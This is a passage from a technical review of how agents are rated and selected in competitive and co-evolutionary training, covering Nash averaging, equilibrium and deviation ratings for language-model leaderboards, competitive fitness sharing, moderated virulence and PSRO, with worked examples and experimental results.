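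In the field with two scissors, the equilibrium gives rock and paper a third each and divides the last third between the two copies of scissors. Any division between the copies is an equilibrium, so the method picks the most even mixture, the one with maximum entropy, which gives each copy a sixth. Rock's rating is then −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and the others also score 0. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning as the payoff, so a 99% chance of winning counts as 4.6 and an even chance as 0.

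The same idea works for tests, with one player choosing an agent and the other choosing a test that the agent will do badly on. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that this game gives the same ratings as the more complicated one in the original proposal. In the exam example, the equilibrium gives each subject a third of the weight, and all four agents score 33%.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had appeared better than people because the collection contained more of the games that suited programs.

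Nash averaging has two drawbacks as a basis for selection. When it rates strategies equally, chance decides which survive. If 100 new agents each copy a random parent, a strategy used by only one parent has about a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation. Also, if no agent can pass a particular test, the equilibrium puts all its weight on such tests, and every agent scores 0.

A tiny change in results can also cause a large change in ratings. Suppose A beats B by 1.5, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats A by a tiny margin. All three score 0. If A instead beats C by a tiny margin, A is unbeaten and B's rating drops to −1.5, while C's stays close to 0. If results are noisy, selection could remove B because of a single close game between A and C. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps and doubt that the method suits designing training curricula.

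### A game between prompts and models

On a language-model leaderboard, two models answer the same prompt and a judge compares the answers. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model.

The king earns between −1 and +1, depending on how much better or worse its model's answer is than the rebel's, and the rebel normally earns the opposite. The prompt player earns the size of the difference, whoever wins. A prompt that every model fails earns nothing, so it can't dominate the ratings as it could in Nash averaging. If the king and the rebel choose the same model, the rebel loses 1, which discourages it from copying the king.

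A model's rating is the average amount the king would gain by switching to it when all three players follow the equilibrium. The rating is never positive, because no switch brings a gain at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues argue that, unlike Elo, which measures average strength, their rating measures a model's strength on the prompts and against the rivals that matter at equilibrium.

Copies are harder to handle in this game because it isn't zero-sum and has many equilibria with different ratings. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they score 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 12. The maximum-entropy equilibrium has both drivers swerving 11 times out of 12. Adding a copy of "go straight" makes the rule select an equilibrium in which one driver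 always swerves and the other never does, so the ratings change even though the copy adds no new behaviour.

Their solution starts with a mixture that spreads its weight over distinct behaviours, then moves gradually towards an equilibrium. With one copy of A and nine of B, the starting mixture gives each behaviour half the weight, whereas an even mixture over all ten copies would give B 90%. It does this by using a version of entropy that accounts for how similar the strategies' payoffs are.

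### Simulated models that pursue a rating

To see where a rating might lead developers, Liu and colleagues simulated models with different levels of several skills, and prompts that test those skills in different proportions. Each round added a model built from random improvements, accepting only one that got the top rating. The prompts stayed fixed in one version, while in another each round also added the best of 64 random prompts. The best prompt under Elo was the one that separated all pairs of models most on average, and under the equilibrium method it was the one with the highest equilibrium rating.

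Over 32 trials, Elo steadily concentrated the models' abilities in the skills that the first prompts tested most, which is the algebra effect from the exam example. Adding prompts strengthened this effect. Once the models differed most in one skill, prompts about that skill separated them best, so the simulation added more of them, which rewarded the skill further. Under equilibrium ratings, the abilities stayed spread across the skills. When the equilibrium prompts changed, new models improved in different areas.

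This is evidence that a rating can narrow what models are good at, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models become alike. Liu and colleagues averaged the skills of all the models and measured how evenly that average was spread across skills. Two specialists with skills (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average as two identical all-rounders with (½, ½). A high spread, as under the equilibrium ratings, therefore doesn't show that the models differ from one another, though a very low spread does mean that most of the ability lies in models with similar profiles.

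The simulation also assumes that the rating alone decides which models enter, whereas real developers have other goals. Liu and colleagues note that nobody can rerun the development of language models under a different rating. The claim that Elo leaderboards make real models more alike is therefore only an inference.

Their test on real answers shows the distortion but involves no training. It used 500 prompts and answers from 17 language models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times. At first, only a few models ranked differently under Elo and the equilibrium rating, by a place or two. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts that Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly on. It fell well down the Elo ranking after they added 250 copies, but it was still first under the equilibrium rating after they added 500.

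Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and may have favoured its own answers, so its first place isn't good evidence of quality. That bias doesn't explain why only the Elo ranking changed after the prompts were copied.

### Deviation ratings and the limits of clone invariance

A rating is clone-invariant if adding a copy of an agent or test leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. A copy here means any agent or test with the same results, even if its code or wording differs. Nash averaging has this property in two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

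They use a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed strategy. For a player who commits to strategy *a*′, the average gain is

δ(*a*′) = Σ σ(*a*)[*G*(*a*′, *a*₋) − *G*(*a*)].

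Here *a* is a combination of strategies, σ(*a*) is its probability, *a*₋ is the other players' part of *a*, and *G* is the player's payoff. The method looks for the distribution that minimizes the largest such gain. It fixes the gains that can't go any lower, then repeats this for the remaining strategies. The final gains are the ratings.

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy gets 0. If we add dynamite, which beats all three, both players throw dynamite at equilibrium. Dynamite then gets 0, and rock, paper and scissors each get −1, because a player who switches to one of them turns a tie into a loss.

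Adding a copy changes none of this. It adds a condition identical to one already in the calculation and new ways to divide probability between the original and the copy, but the possible gains stay the same. Marris and colleagues prove that mixtures are harmless too, since an agent that throws rock and paper equally often gets the average of their ratings.

Clone-invariant ratings don't change when more agents copy a strategy, but they can change when a strategy disappears from the population. Marris and colleagues sampled players for a variant of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for choosing the same throw. A simple average rated rock highest when they sampled evenly and scissors highest when most players favoured paper. Deviation ratings, which are clone-invariant, rated all three throws equally in both cases. But when few players used scissors and none specialised in it,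 the cycle disappeared and paper had the advantage over rock. A clone-invariant rating can therefore reward the wrong strategy after a population has lost one of its types.

The method also has practical costs:

- It needs a result for every combination of strategies, whereas Elo can work from scattered games. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight judgments per comparison, Liu and colleagues needed 544,000 judgments.
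- It can require as many rounds of optimisation as there are strategies, though each round is a standard linear program.
- It may not pick a single winner. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, four models from four different companies tied for first because they excelled at different tasks.
- The proof doesn't cover near-copies. In the equilibrium method of Liu and colleagues, which has the same limit, rankings changed only gradually when they added up to 1,000 prompts whose payoffs differed slightly from the originals.

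The ties may help diversity. Selection that keeps all the top-rated models would keep four sets of strengths on LiveBench, while selection that keeps one winner would need another way to break the tie.

Marris and colleagues also tested ratings as a way to select strategies. They began with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly discarded the lowest-rated quarter and replaced them with new random ones. They measured how much a player could still gain by deviating to any strategy the full game allows. In a three-player version of poker, which is zero-sum, both the simple average and the deviation rating reduced this gain. In Sheriff, a negotiation game that isn't zero-sum, only the deviation rating reduced it.

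This is direct evidence that a rating affects which strategies survive and how robust they are. It doesn't show an effect on convergence, because Marris and colleagues didn't measure how similar the surviving strategies were. Successful strategies also couldn't spread by inheritance, because the replacements were new random strategies.

### Separate scores for selection and progress

The score that selects agents can differ from the score that records their progress. *ShuttleArena* (2026) calculates Elo-style ratings for a badminton simulation against a fixed pool of opponents, but only to summarise training afterwards. The learners never receive these ratings as a reward, so they can't adapt to their quirks.

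*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) applies the same separation to an evolving population. Its 12 agents all use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and differ only in their prompts. They negotiate in pairs over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. An agent's score is the share of its private value that it secures, or zero if there is no deal.

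In each generation, selection uses an agent's average score against five of its current rivals. A frozen reference panel of six original agents measures progress but does not affect selection. Each run lasts 40 generations, and two agents are replaced in each generation. A replacement combines one agent's prompt with information about how a more successful rival behaves.

The panel score can rise without any agent improving. The original prompts averaged about 0.65 and the best scored 0.771, so a population that filled up with copies of the best prompt would rise to 0.771 without producing anything new. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if its final average exceeds 0.771. They based this threshold on 54 games per prompt because six-game estimates of the best prompt's score ranged from 0.737 to 0.880.

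They compared three ways of making the new prompt, with three runs each.

| How the new prompt is made | Panel score, start and end | Successful runs | Copies among the final 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add short rules drawn from the rival's replies | 0.65, 0.850 | 3 of 3 | 5 to 10 |
| Add the rival's replies themselves | 0.65, 0.835 | 3 of 3 | 5 to 10 |
| Rewrite the whole prompt | 0.66, 0.738 | 0 of 3 | 1 to 3 |

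In the successful runs, performance against the panel rose while the variety of prompts fell, so the panel score alone would not have revealed the drop in variety.

The rating can't explain why some runs produced more copies than others, because all nine used the same rating. The method of inheritance is a better explanation. Agents take more from a rival the further ahead it is, and nothing if it isn't ahead. Adding nothing to a prompt produces an exact copy, whereas rewriting it usually changes the wording, so copies probably become more common as scores even out. Chong and colleagues didn't run a version that selected on a fixed standard, so their results don't show how much the relative score contributed to the loss of variety.

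### Fixed and changing evaluators

*Beyond Static Evaluation*, the capture-the-flag study by Li and colleagues, compared methods that select strategies differently but record progress the same way. Their method selects strategies by testing them against a growing pool of opponents that includes past champions, while two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, use a fixed set of opponents. Each method ran three times with each of two language models, starting from the same four handwritten strategies and lasting 400 rounds.

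Every 40 rounds, the best strategy played 20 games against each of ten fixed opponents, five of which took no part in selection. The combined score was 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the average winning margin. A margin of five points or more counted as 1, and a negative margin counted as 0. The table gives the final averages.

| Method | Opponents used for selection | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
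|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | fixed set plus past champions | 0.526 | 0.505 |
| ShinkaEvolve | fixed set | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| OpenEvolve | fixed set | 0.382 | 0.257 |

The changing evaluator did better with both models, but Li and colleagues did not equalize computation across the methods, only the number of rounds. Their own method also played extra games to check promising strategies. In early trials, scores from three games per opponent correlated at only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. Selecting on such a noisy score is close to random, so better measurement could account for much of the changing evaluator's advantage.

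Their method also deliberately changes how much each opponent counts. When a new champion appears, the method doubles the weight of the opponent that champion does worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, that opponent's weight rises from 20% to 40% and the others fall to 15% each. Adding copies of that opponent would shift a simple average in the same direction. The doubling directs effort towards a known weakness, but repeatedly doubling the same opponent's weight could also make the strategies specialise against it.

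Each test that removed a single feature was run only once, so these tests can't establish how much each feature contributed. The drop of 0.071 without past champions is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.108 among the three full runs with the same language model. Removing only the extra weighting gave 0.424, slightly below the 0.432 from removing all three features.

Scores against a fixed panel also don't determine which of two strategies would win a direct match. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve's strategies scored lower than ShinkaEvolve's against the ten fixed opponents but did better when the two sets played each other.

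## Does sharing or capping the reward for winning keep a population varied?

Sharing the reward for a win can keep different strategies in a population, because a win that few others achieve becomes worth more. Capping the reward makes the biggest winners less likely to reproduce. This keeps the agents' scores different, so selection can still favor some agents over others, but it doesn't stop them from becoming alike.

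### Dividing the point for each win

In *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution*, Rosin and Belew (1995) proposed competitive fitness sharing. Each opponent is worth one point, and the agents that beat it split the point equally.

Suppose nine agents beat opponents 1 and 2, while a tenth beats only opponent 3. If we count wins, each of the nine scores 2 and the tenth scores 1. With sharing, each of the nine scores 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and the tenth scores 1 because no other agent beats opponent 3.

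Sharing greatly improves the tenth agent's chance of leaving descendants. Suppose each of ten new agents copies a parent drawn with probability proportional to its score. With a simple count, the tenth agent has 1 of the 19 points, so its strategy disappears in one generation with probability (18/19)¹⁰, or about 58%. With sharing, it has 1 of the 3 points, and the probability falls to (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

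A rare strategy's advantage shrinks as it spreads. Suppose a share *x* of a large population beats opponents 1 and 2, and the rest beat opponent 3. Their scores are then in the ratio 2/*x* to 1/(1 − *x*). The scores are equal when *x* is two-thirds, so both strategies survive, as both choices do in a minority game.

Sharing stops a strategy from gaining points when more agents use it, but a strategy still gains points when there are more copies of an opponent it beats. Suppose each agent in the exam with eight algebra tests, one geometry test and one probability test passes every test in one subject and no others. Sharing would lead to algebra, geometry and probability specialists in the ratio 8:1:1. Algebra specialists would still be over-represented, but the other two groups would survive, whereas selection on the simple average would eliminate them.

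An older form of fitness sharing divides rewards among genetically similar agents, so someone has to decide how close two agents must be to count as similar. Rosin and Belew's rule avoids this decision because agents share only when they beat the same opponent. Cartlidge says that later researchers used the names "implicit sharing" and "resource sharing" for much the same idea. But in Chong, Tiño and Yao's prisoner's dilemma experiment, competitive fitness sharing clearly improved the top strategy, while implicit sharing did not.

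In 1997, Rosin and Belew tested their rule on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Nim has a known winning strategy, which provides an outside standard for judging evolved players. Alongside the rule, Rosin and Belew tested two other new methods: shared sampling, which picks a strong and varied set of opponents, and a hall of fame, which keeps past champions as opponents. They also analyzed diversity, extinction, drift and progress in the arms race.

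Other researchers have since used the three methods together. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018), for example, used all three to evolve battle tactics, with sharing meant to stop distinct groups of strategies from dying out too early. Results from the combined methods can't show how much sharing contributes.

### When there are no rare wins to reward

Sharing can't distinguish between agents that all have the same results. If every parasite beats every host, all the hosts score zero and all the parasites get equal shares, however varied either side is. But sharing may make this outcome less likely. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) points out that rewarding hosts for rare victories lowers the chance that some parasite is left with no host that can beat it.

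Rosin also proposed penalizing unbeatable agents slightly by adding a "phantom parasite", an imaginary opponent that beats every agent that has won all its contests and loses to all the others. An agent that wins ten contests out of ten then scores about the same as one that wins nine. As Cartlidge notes, agents still do best by winning nearly all their contests, so the penalty does little to limit how often they win.

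Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), tested a stronger cap called moderated virulence. Let *x* be a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the most successful current parasite. Its fitness is

*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²,

where λ is the virulence, set between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − *x*/λ)², so fitness peaks at 1 when *x* equals λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite with three-quarters as many wins as the leader has fitness 2 − 1 = 1. The leader itself has fitness 8/3 − 16/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

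| Wins relative to the leader, *x* | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Cartlidge and Bullock chose parents by tournament, drawing five agents and letting the fittest reproduce. Only the order of the scores matters in a tournament, so a parasite at 0.75 always beats the leader, even though the difference between 1 and 0.89 is small.

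The cap has to act before the populations disengage. Once every parasite beats every host, all the parasites have *x* = 1 and therefore the same fitness, whatever λ is.

### The counting-ones experiment

Cartlidge and Bullock first tried moderation on the "greater than" game, in which the string with more ones wins. The 100-bit strings started as all zeros, and each agent met five random opponents. Mutation changed bits to ones 75% of the time in parasites and 50% of the time in hosts, which gave the parasites an advantage.

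In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between generations 250 and 500. Each time, the parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. Cartlidge and Bullock then repeated the run with the same random seed but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both kept up a high standard.

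These are illustrative runs, not averages, though Cartlidge and Bullock say the pattern held over a range of mutation rates and tournament sizes. Larger populations and more opponents per agent also made disengagement rarer, because agents were more likely to meet an opponent they could beat or lose to.

### Sharing and moderation in a matching game

Cartlidge and Bullock compared moderation with sharing in a second game to find out whether moderation was just another way of keeping agents different. Hosts try to match parasites, and parasites try to avoid being matched. Each side has 50 strings of 100 bits. A contest uses either the positions where the parasite has ones or those where it has zeros, and the host wins if it matches the parasite in at least 30 of those positions. The chance that the contest uses the ones rises with their number, from 50% when the parasite has 50 ones to about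 88% when it has 57.

Hosts can easily become specialists. Against a parasite with 50 ones, a host made entirely of ones matches all 50 positions when the contest uses ones and none when it uses zeros, so it wins half the time. A host with 50 ones in random places matches about 25 positions either way, which is usually too few to win. A good generalist needs ones and zeros in the right places, and at first most steps toward that arrangement bring no extra wins.

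Cartlidge and Bullock ran the game with and without each method and described a typical run of each kind.

| | No sharing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Full virulence (λ = 1)** | Hosts cycle between mostly ones and mostly zeros, and the sides occasionally disengage | Hosts split into two lasting groups, each good at one half of the game |
| **Moderated (λ = 0.5)** | Hosts settle on generalist strategies | Hosts split into two groups at first, then become generalists |

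Sharing ended the cycling and kept two kinds of host alive, but the populations settled into a stable but mediocre state. As a group, the hosts won about half their contests, though each host was helpless in the half of the game it had not specialized in.

Moderation favoured parasites that hosts could sometimes match, so hosts could succeed without concentrating on one half of the game. The parasites remained difficult opponents because they kept close to an even mixture of ones and zeros, which is the hardest to match. The experiment shows only typical runs, so it doesn't establish how often each outcome occurs.

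### Why sharing can keep generalists out

Cartlidge's coin-guessing example shows how sharing can make a mediocre state stable. Suppose ten coins land, five heads and five tails, and each is worth one point, divided among the agents that guess it correctly. Five agents always guess heads and five always guess tails. Each agent guesses five coins correctly and splits the point for each coin with four others, so every agent scores 1.

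If an eleventh agent joins and guesses at random, it also guesses five coins correctly on average, but it always splits the point six ways, so it averages 5/6, or about 0.83. The specialists split a point six ways only when the newcomer also guesses that coin correctly, and five ways otherwise, so they average about 0.92. With a simple count of correct guesses, all three kinds would have averaged 5 and selection would have been neutral. Sharing makes the random guesser slightly worse off than the specialists, even though it is the only kind whose average number of correct guesses can't be lowered by a biased coin.

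Sharing doesn't keep out every generalist. In the first example, an agent that beat all three opponents would earn at least as much as any specialist, because it would collect a share of every point. Sharing does keep generalists out when they win no more often than specialists, or when an agent's steps towards becoming a generalist lose it more wins than they gain.

### Different strategies and different scores

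Sharing preserves different strategies because it reduces competition between agents that beat different opponents. Moderation favours parasites that beat some hosts and lose to others, which preserves differences in score. In the run with moderation but no sharing, the hosts were good generalists but had not split into distinct groups.

Cartlidge and Bullock also note that disengagement often increases genetic diversity. Random copying removes variety, but mutation altered most of the new strings in their experiments, so weaker variants could build up once selection stopped removing them.

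The distinction between strategies and scores helps explain the trouble with R-Zero. Its proposer's reward peaks when half the solver's answers agree. This resembles moderation with λ = 0.5, where *f* is 4*x*(1 − *x*), although the reward depends on agreement instead of wins relative to a leader. It favours problems of middling difficulty, even if they are all the same kind of problem. R-Zero's penalty for repeated wording is closer to sharing, but it groups problems by their text instead of by what they test.

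There is some evidence that a system may need both methods. Juillé and Pollack used resource sharing when they evolved cellular automata in the 1990s, but according to Cartlidge and Bullock, they still had to moderate the tests to prevent disengagement.

### The price of easier opponents

Moderation weakens the push towards the best solution because it rewards parasites for not exploiting some of their opponents' weaknesses. Cartlidge and Bullock found that with low virulence, the populations could stay fully engaged but stop improving before they reached the optimum, which required stronger selection. Similarly, in Chong, Tiño and Yao's experiment, reduced virulence made the top strategy worse at beating unfamiliar opponents.

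The right value of λ also changes during a run, because moderation helps most when one side is pulling ahead and is mainly a drawback when the two are evenly matched. In 2003, Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way of adjusting λ automatically.

Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud proposed a method called autonomous virulence adaptation in 2011. It lowers λ a little whenever a population's average score is above a target of 0.56, and raises it when the average is below. With their settings, if the average stayed at 0.9, λ would take about 60 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75. The adjustment is much faster in the first few generations, when an unequal contest could otherwise disengage at once. *Substitution of the Fittest* reports that the method worked on sorting networks and maze navigation as well as on simple number games.

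### What improved the cellular automata?

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each applying the same rule to its own state and its neighbours' states. In the density classification task, the automaton has to determine whether its starting row contains more ones or more zeros. Each update uses only nearby states, so information about the whole row has to pass from cell to cell.

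Juillé and Pollack had found that sharing combined with co-evolving tests produced much better automata than using neither, and they credited co-evolution. In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (1999) examined the effects of sharing and co-evolution separately. They ran each of three set-ups 50 times, evolving 200 automata with rows of 149 cells for 1,000 generations. Where the tests also evolved, they were a population of 200 starting rows. The table gives the proportion of runs that produced an automaton that reached each level of accuracy on a harder set of tests.

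| Accuracy reached | Neither method | Sharing only | Sharing and evolving tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 6% | 10% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues concluded that the gains depended largely on sharing. Up to an accuracy of 0.75, adding sharing raised the success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points, while evolving the tests as well added only 4 to 8 points. Paredis had also found earlier that co-evolution without sharing produced no automata at the 0.70 level, because the two populations took turns exploiting each other.

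The results at 0.80 fit this conclusion less well, with sharing adding 4 points and evolving tests adding 17. With 50 runs per set-up, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance, and even the gaps of 17 and 19 points have only borderline statistical significance.

The comparison also lacks a fourth set-up, Juillé and Pollack's version of co-evolution without sharing. Werfel and colleagues relied instead on Paredis's result, which came from a somewhat different version. If co-evolution worked because of the moderated tests, a run with moderation but no sharing might have done better than Paredis's did. The evidence therefore supports the claim that sharing helps, but it doesn't show that co-evolution contributed little.

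The methods affected how often the search succeeded more than how good its best result was. The best automaton scored 0.817 both with neither method and with sharing alone, and 0.826 with both methods. Variety also slowed early progress. The average time to reach an accuracy of 0.65 rose from 14 generations with neither method to 33 with sharing alone and 84 with both.

Werfel and colleagues measured diversity as the average number of entries, out of 128, on which two automata's rules differed. It began at about 64 in every set-up and fell sharply within a few generations, as the fittest automata and their descendants took over. Sharing didn't prevent this initial loss, but it did affect diversity afterwards. In one typical run without either method, the average fell from about 18 to 12 over nearly 800 generations. With sharing it stayed near 17.5, and with both methods it rose from about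 15 to 21.

These trends come from one run of each kind, and differences between rules don't always mean differences in behaviour. Still, the trends suggest that the two methods work together. Tests that adapt to the common automata may keep creating rare victories, which sharing then makes valuable. But co-evolving tests can also narrow what agents learn. Pagie and Mitchell later compared ordinary and co-evolutionary search and found that tests evolved to exploit poor strategies, which could make good strategies less general.

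### Substituting the fittest

*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) replaces the reward formula with direct changes to both populations. It takes the gap δ between the two sides' average scores, which range from 0 to 1. Whenever the gap grows from one generation to the next, the method calculates

κ = *n*δ^(1/δ),

where *n* is the size of each population. In the population that is ahead, the κ worst agents replace the κ best, and everyone's score falls by δ. In the one that is behind, the κ best replace the κ worst, and everyone's score rises by δ. Scores stay between 0 and 1.

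The formula replaces very few individuals when the gap is small, about 2% of each population at a gap of 0.3, but 25% at a gap of 0.5. Once κ exceeds half the population, the best and worst groups overlap and only *n* − κ replacements take effect. The intervention is therefore strongest at a gap of about 0.64 and weakens as the populations get closer to disengaging. At a gap of 1 it has no effect, so like moderation, it can prevent full disengagement but not reverse it.

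Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, who devised substitution, compared it with autonomous virulence adaptation in the "greater than" game. They tested 50 combinations of mutation bias, each in 50 runs of 1,000 generations. Substitution kept the two sides engaged in every run for 38 combinations, and virulence adaptation did so for 12. The comparison somewhat favours substitution, because the settings for virulence adaptation came from shorter experiments with a narrower range of biases.

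Greater engagement did not produce better hosts. Hosts reached the maximum of 100 ones in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations with substitution and 21 with virulence adaptation. When the parasites had a very large advantage, virulence adaptation brought the hosts closer to the maximum. Some of its breakdowns mattered less because they happened after the hosts had found the best solution.

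Substitution can directly reduce variety, because each replacement removes one agent and duplicates another. In one of Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's examples, six parasites have different scores between 0 and 0.8. Substitution replaces the two best with copies of the two worst, leaving only four distinct parasites. In longer runs, whole lines of unusually strong parasites suddenly disappeared. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge call this a "cull" and did not see it with virulence adaptation. They warn that culls could cause sudden disengagement in more realistic problems.

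## Do varied opponents or a bonus for being different prevent convergence?

Varied opponents make agents harder to exploit and less likely to cycle, but they don't reliably keep the agents different from one another. If every agent practises against the same broad pool, they may all learn the same all-round strategy. A bonus for being different acts on the agents directly, and in several games it has also lowered exploitability, but too large a bonus can do more harm than good.

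### Keeping old champions as opponents

The hall of fame, one of the methods that Rosin and Belew tested in 1997, stores the best agent from every past generation. New agents play a sample of these champions as well as their current rivals, so they score lower if they can no longer beat an earlier strategy.

Shared sampling picks current opponents that expose different weaknesses. It starts with the agent that won the most games in the previous generation, then adds the one that did best against the players the first agent couldn't beat, and so on. Suppose A beat players 1 to 6, B beat players 1 to 5, and C beat only players 7 and 8. Choosing two opponents by number of wins would give A and B, but shared sampling chooses A and C, which together beat all eight players.

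In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001) combined both methods with competitive fitness sharing. They evolved two populations of networks to play Go on small boards and gave the weaker side extra points to keep the contest even. The table shows the average number of generations the networks needed to beat gnugo, a rule-based Go program.

| Version | Generations |
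|---|---|
| All three methods | 7 |
| No hall of fame | 12 |
| No shared sampling | 20 |
| No fitness sharing | 29 |

The hall of fame made the smallest difference, perhaps because the run was so short that the networks had few old champions to forget. In a separate comparison, networks that evolved by playing gnugo took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving. Co-evolved networks took five generations to beat it, and by the seventh they could beat every network from the other run.

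Gnugo is a weak benchmark, since it apparently wasn't designed for such small boards, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. The experiment shows that these methods speed up learning, but Lubberts and Miikkulainen didn't measure whether the networks stayed different.

### From fictitious play to PSRO

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's past strategies. Fictitious self-play extends this to learning agents by training them against an even mixture of past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

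New strategies can be slow to appear. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent plays rock, the second learns paper. The third faces an even mix of rock and paper, against which paper is still best, so it becomes a clone of the second. Scissors can't appear before the fourth agent.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, replaces the even mixture with one calculated from the agents' results. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace it partly to the double oracle algorithm from research on planning, and partly to the "Nash memory", an archive that co-evolution researchers designed to stop populations from forgetting useful strategies. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to a given mixture of opponents. The loop has four steps:

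1. Play the agents against each other and fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Solve the matrix for a mixture of agents, usually a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture, whose members stay fixed in the meantime.
4. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 1.

Two rounds are enough to solve rock-paper-scissors.

| | Agents | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability of the mixture | New agent |
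|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| Round 2 | rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| Afterwards | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | 0 | none does better than zero |

Plain self-play also moves from rock to paper to scissors, but then it returns to rock. PSRO stops because it has kept all three throws and can mix them.

In large games, steps 1 and 3 are only approximate. Researchers estimate the payoffs from simulated matches and use reinforcement learning to look for a best response. If training finds no better agent, the population may be at equilibrium, or the training may have been too short.

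The equilibrium mixture can also be a poor opponent to train against. In round 2 above, the mixture is all paper, so the new agent never plays against rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed projected replicator dynamics, which gives every existing agent a minimum share of the practice games.

But a broader mixture doesn't always help. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mixtures on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. After 154 million steps of play, the estimated population exploitability was 0.19 with the equilibrium mixture, 0.23 with an even mixture and 0.37 with projected replicator dynamics. The gap between 0.19 and 0.23 is within the variation between runs, but 0.37 is clearly worse.

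### A safe population can be uniform

A population can have low exploitability even if its agents are all the same. If three players each throw rock, paper and scissors equally often, no opponent can gain against them, although all three behave identically. An even mixture of a rock specialist, a paper specialist and a scissors specialist is just as safe.

Training against a broad pool can favour the uniform population. Suppose each learner faces all three specialists and tries to make its worst average result as good as possible. Its average results against the three add up to zero, so the worst of them can't be better than zero. It reaches zero only by playing all three moves equally often. Every learner therefore arrives at the same strategy, even though its opponents are as different as the game allows.

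The Core War runs may have shown something similar. Longer histories of opponents reduced cycling there, while the results of separate runs grew more alike.

*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between learners, the trainers they practise against and the evaluators that test them. If we want a single strong agent, we need varied trainers to expose its weaknesses and varied evaluators to check that they are gone, but it may not matter if the learners all become alike. In the paper's simpler games, a varied set of evaluators estimated true performance better than a uniform set did.

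Varied learners are useful too. In a cyclic game, there is always a strategy that beats an agent that can't randomise, so the population needs several such agents to mix between. Specialists can also score more against a weak opponent, if we know which one to use. Against someone who always throws scissors, a rock specialist wins every game, while an agent that plays all three moves equally often averages a score of zero.

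### Practising only against opponents an agent can beat

Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified training to produce specialists. In each round, every agent with a nonzero probability in the equilibrium trains only against the agents it beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. They describe the idea as amplifying strengths and ignoring weaknesses.

Agents become more alike when they train against opponents that beat them, rather than opponents they beat. For example, a rock-leaner, a paper-leaner and a scissors-leaner might each throw their favourite move half the time. Against the scissors-leaner, the rock-leaner gains by throwing more rock, which makes it more distinctive. Against the paper-leaner, it gains by throwing more scissors, which makes it more like the scissors-leaner. If all three train against the opponent that beats them, their differences start to shrink.

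Balduzzi and colleagues compared rectified training with self-play and two ordinary forms of PSRO on Blotto and on a related game about placing servers near customers. With the same number of training calls, the rectified population beat those from all the other methods. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent, but it slightly outperformed both ordinary forms of PSRO in Blotto when they kept every version it had produced, so keeping earlier agents can help a lot.

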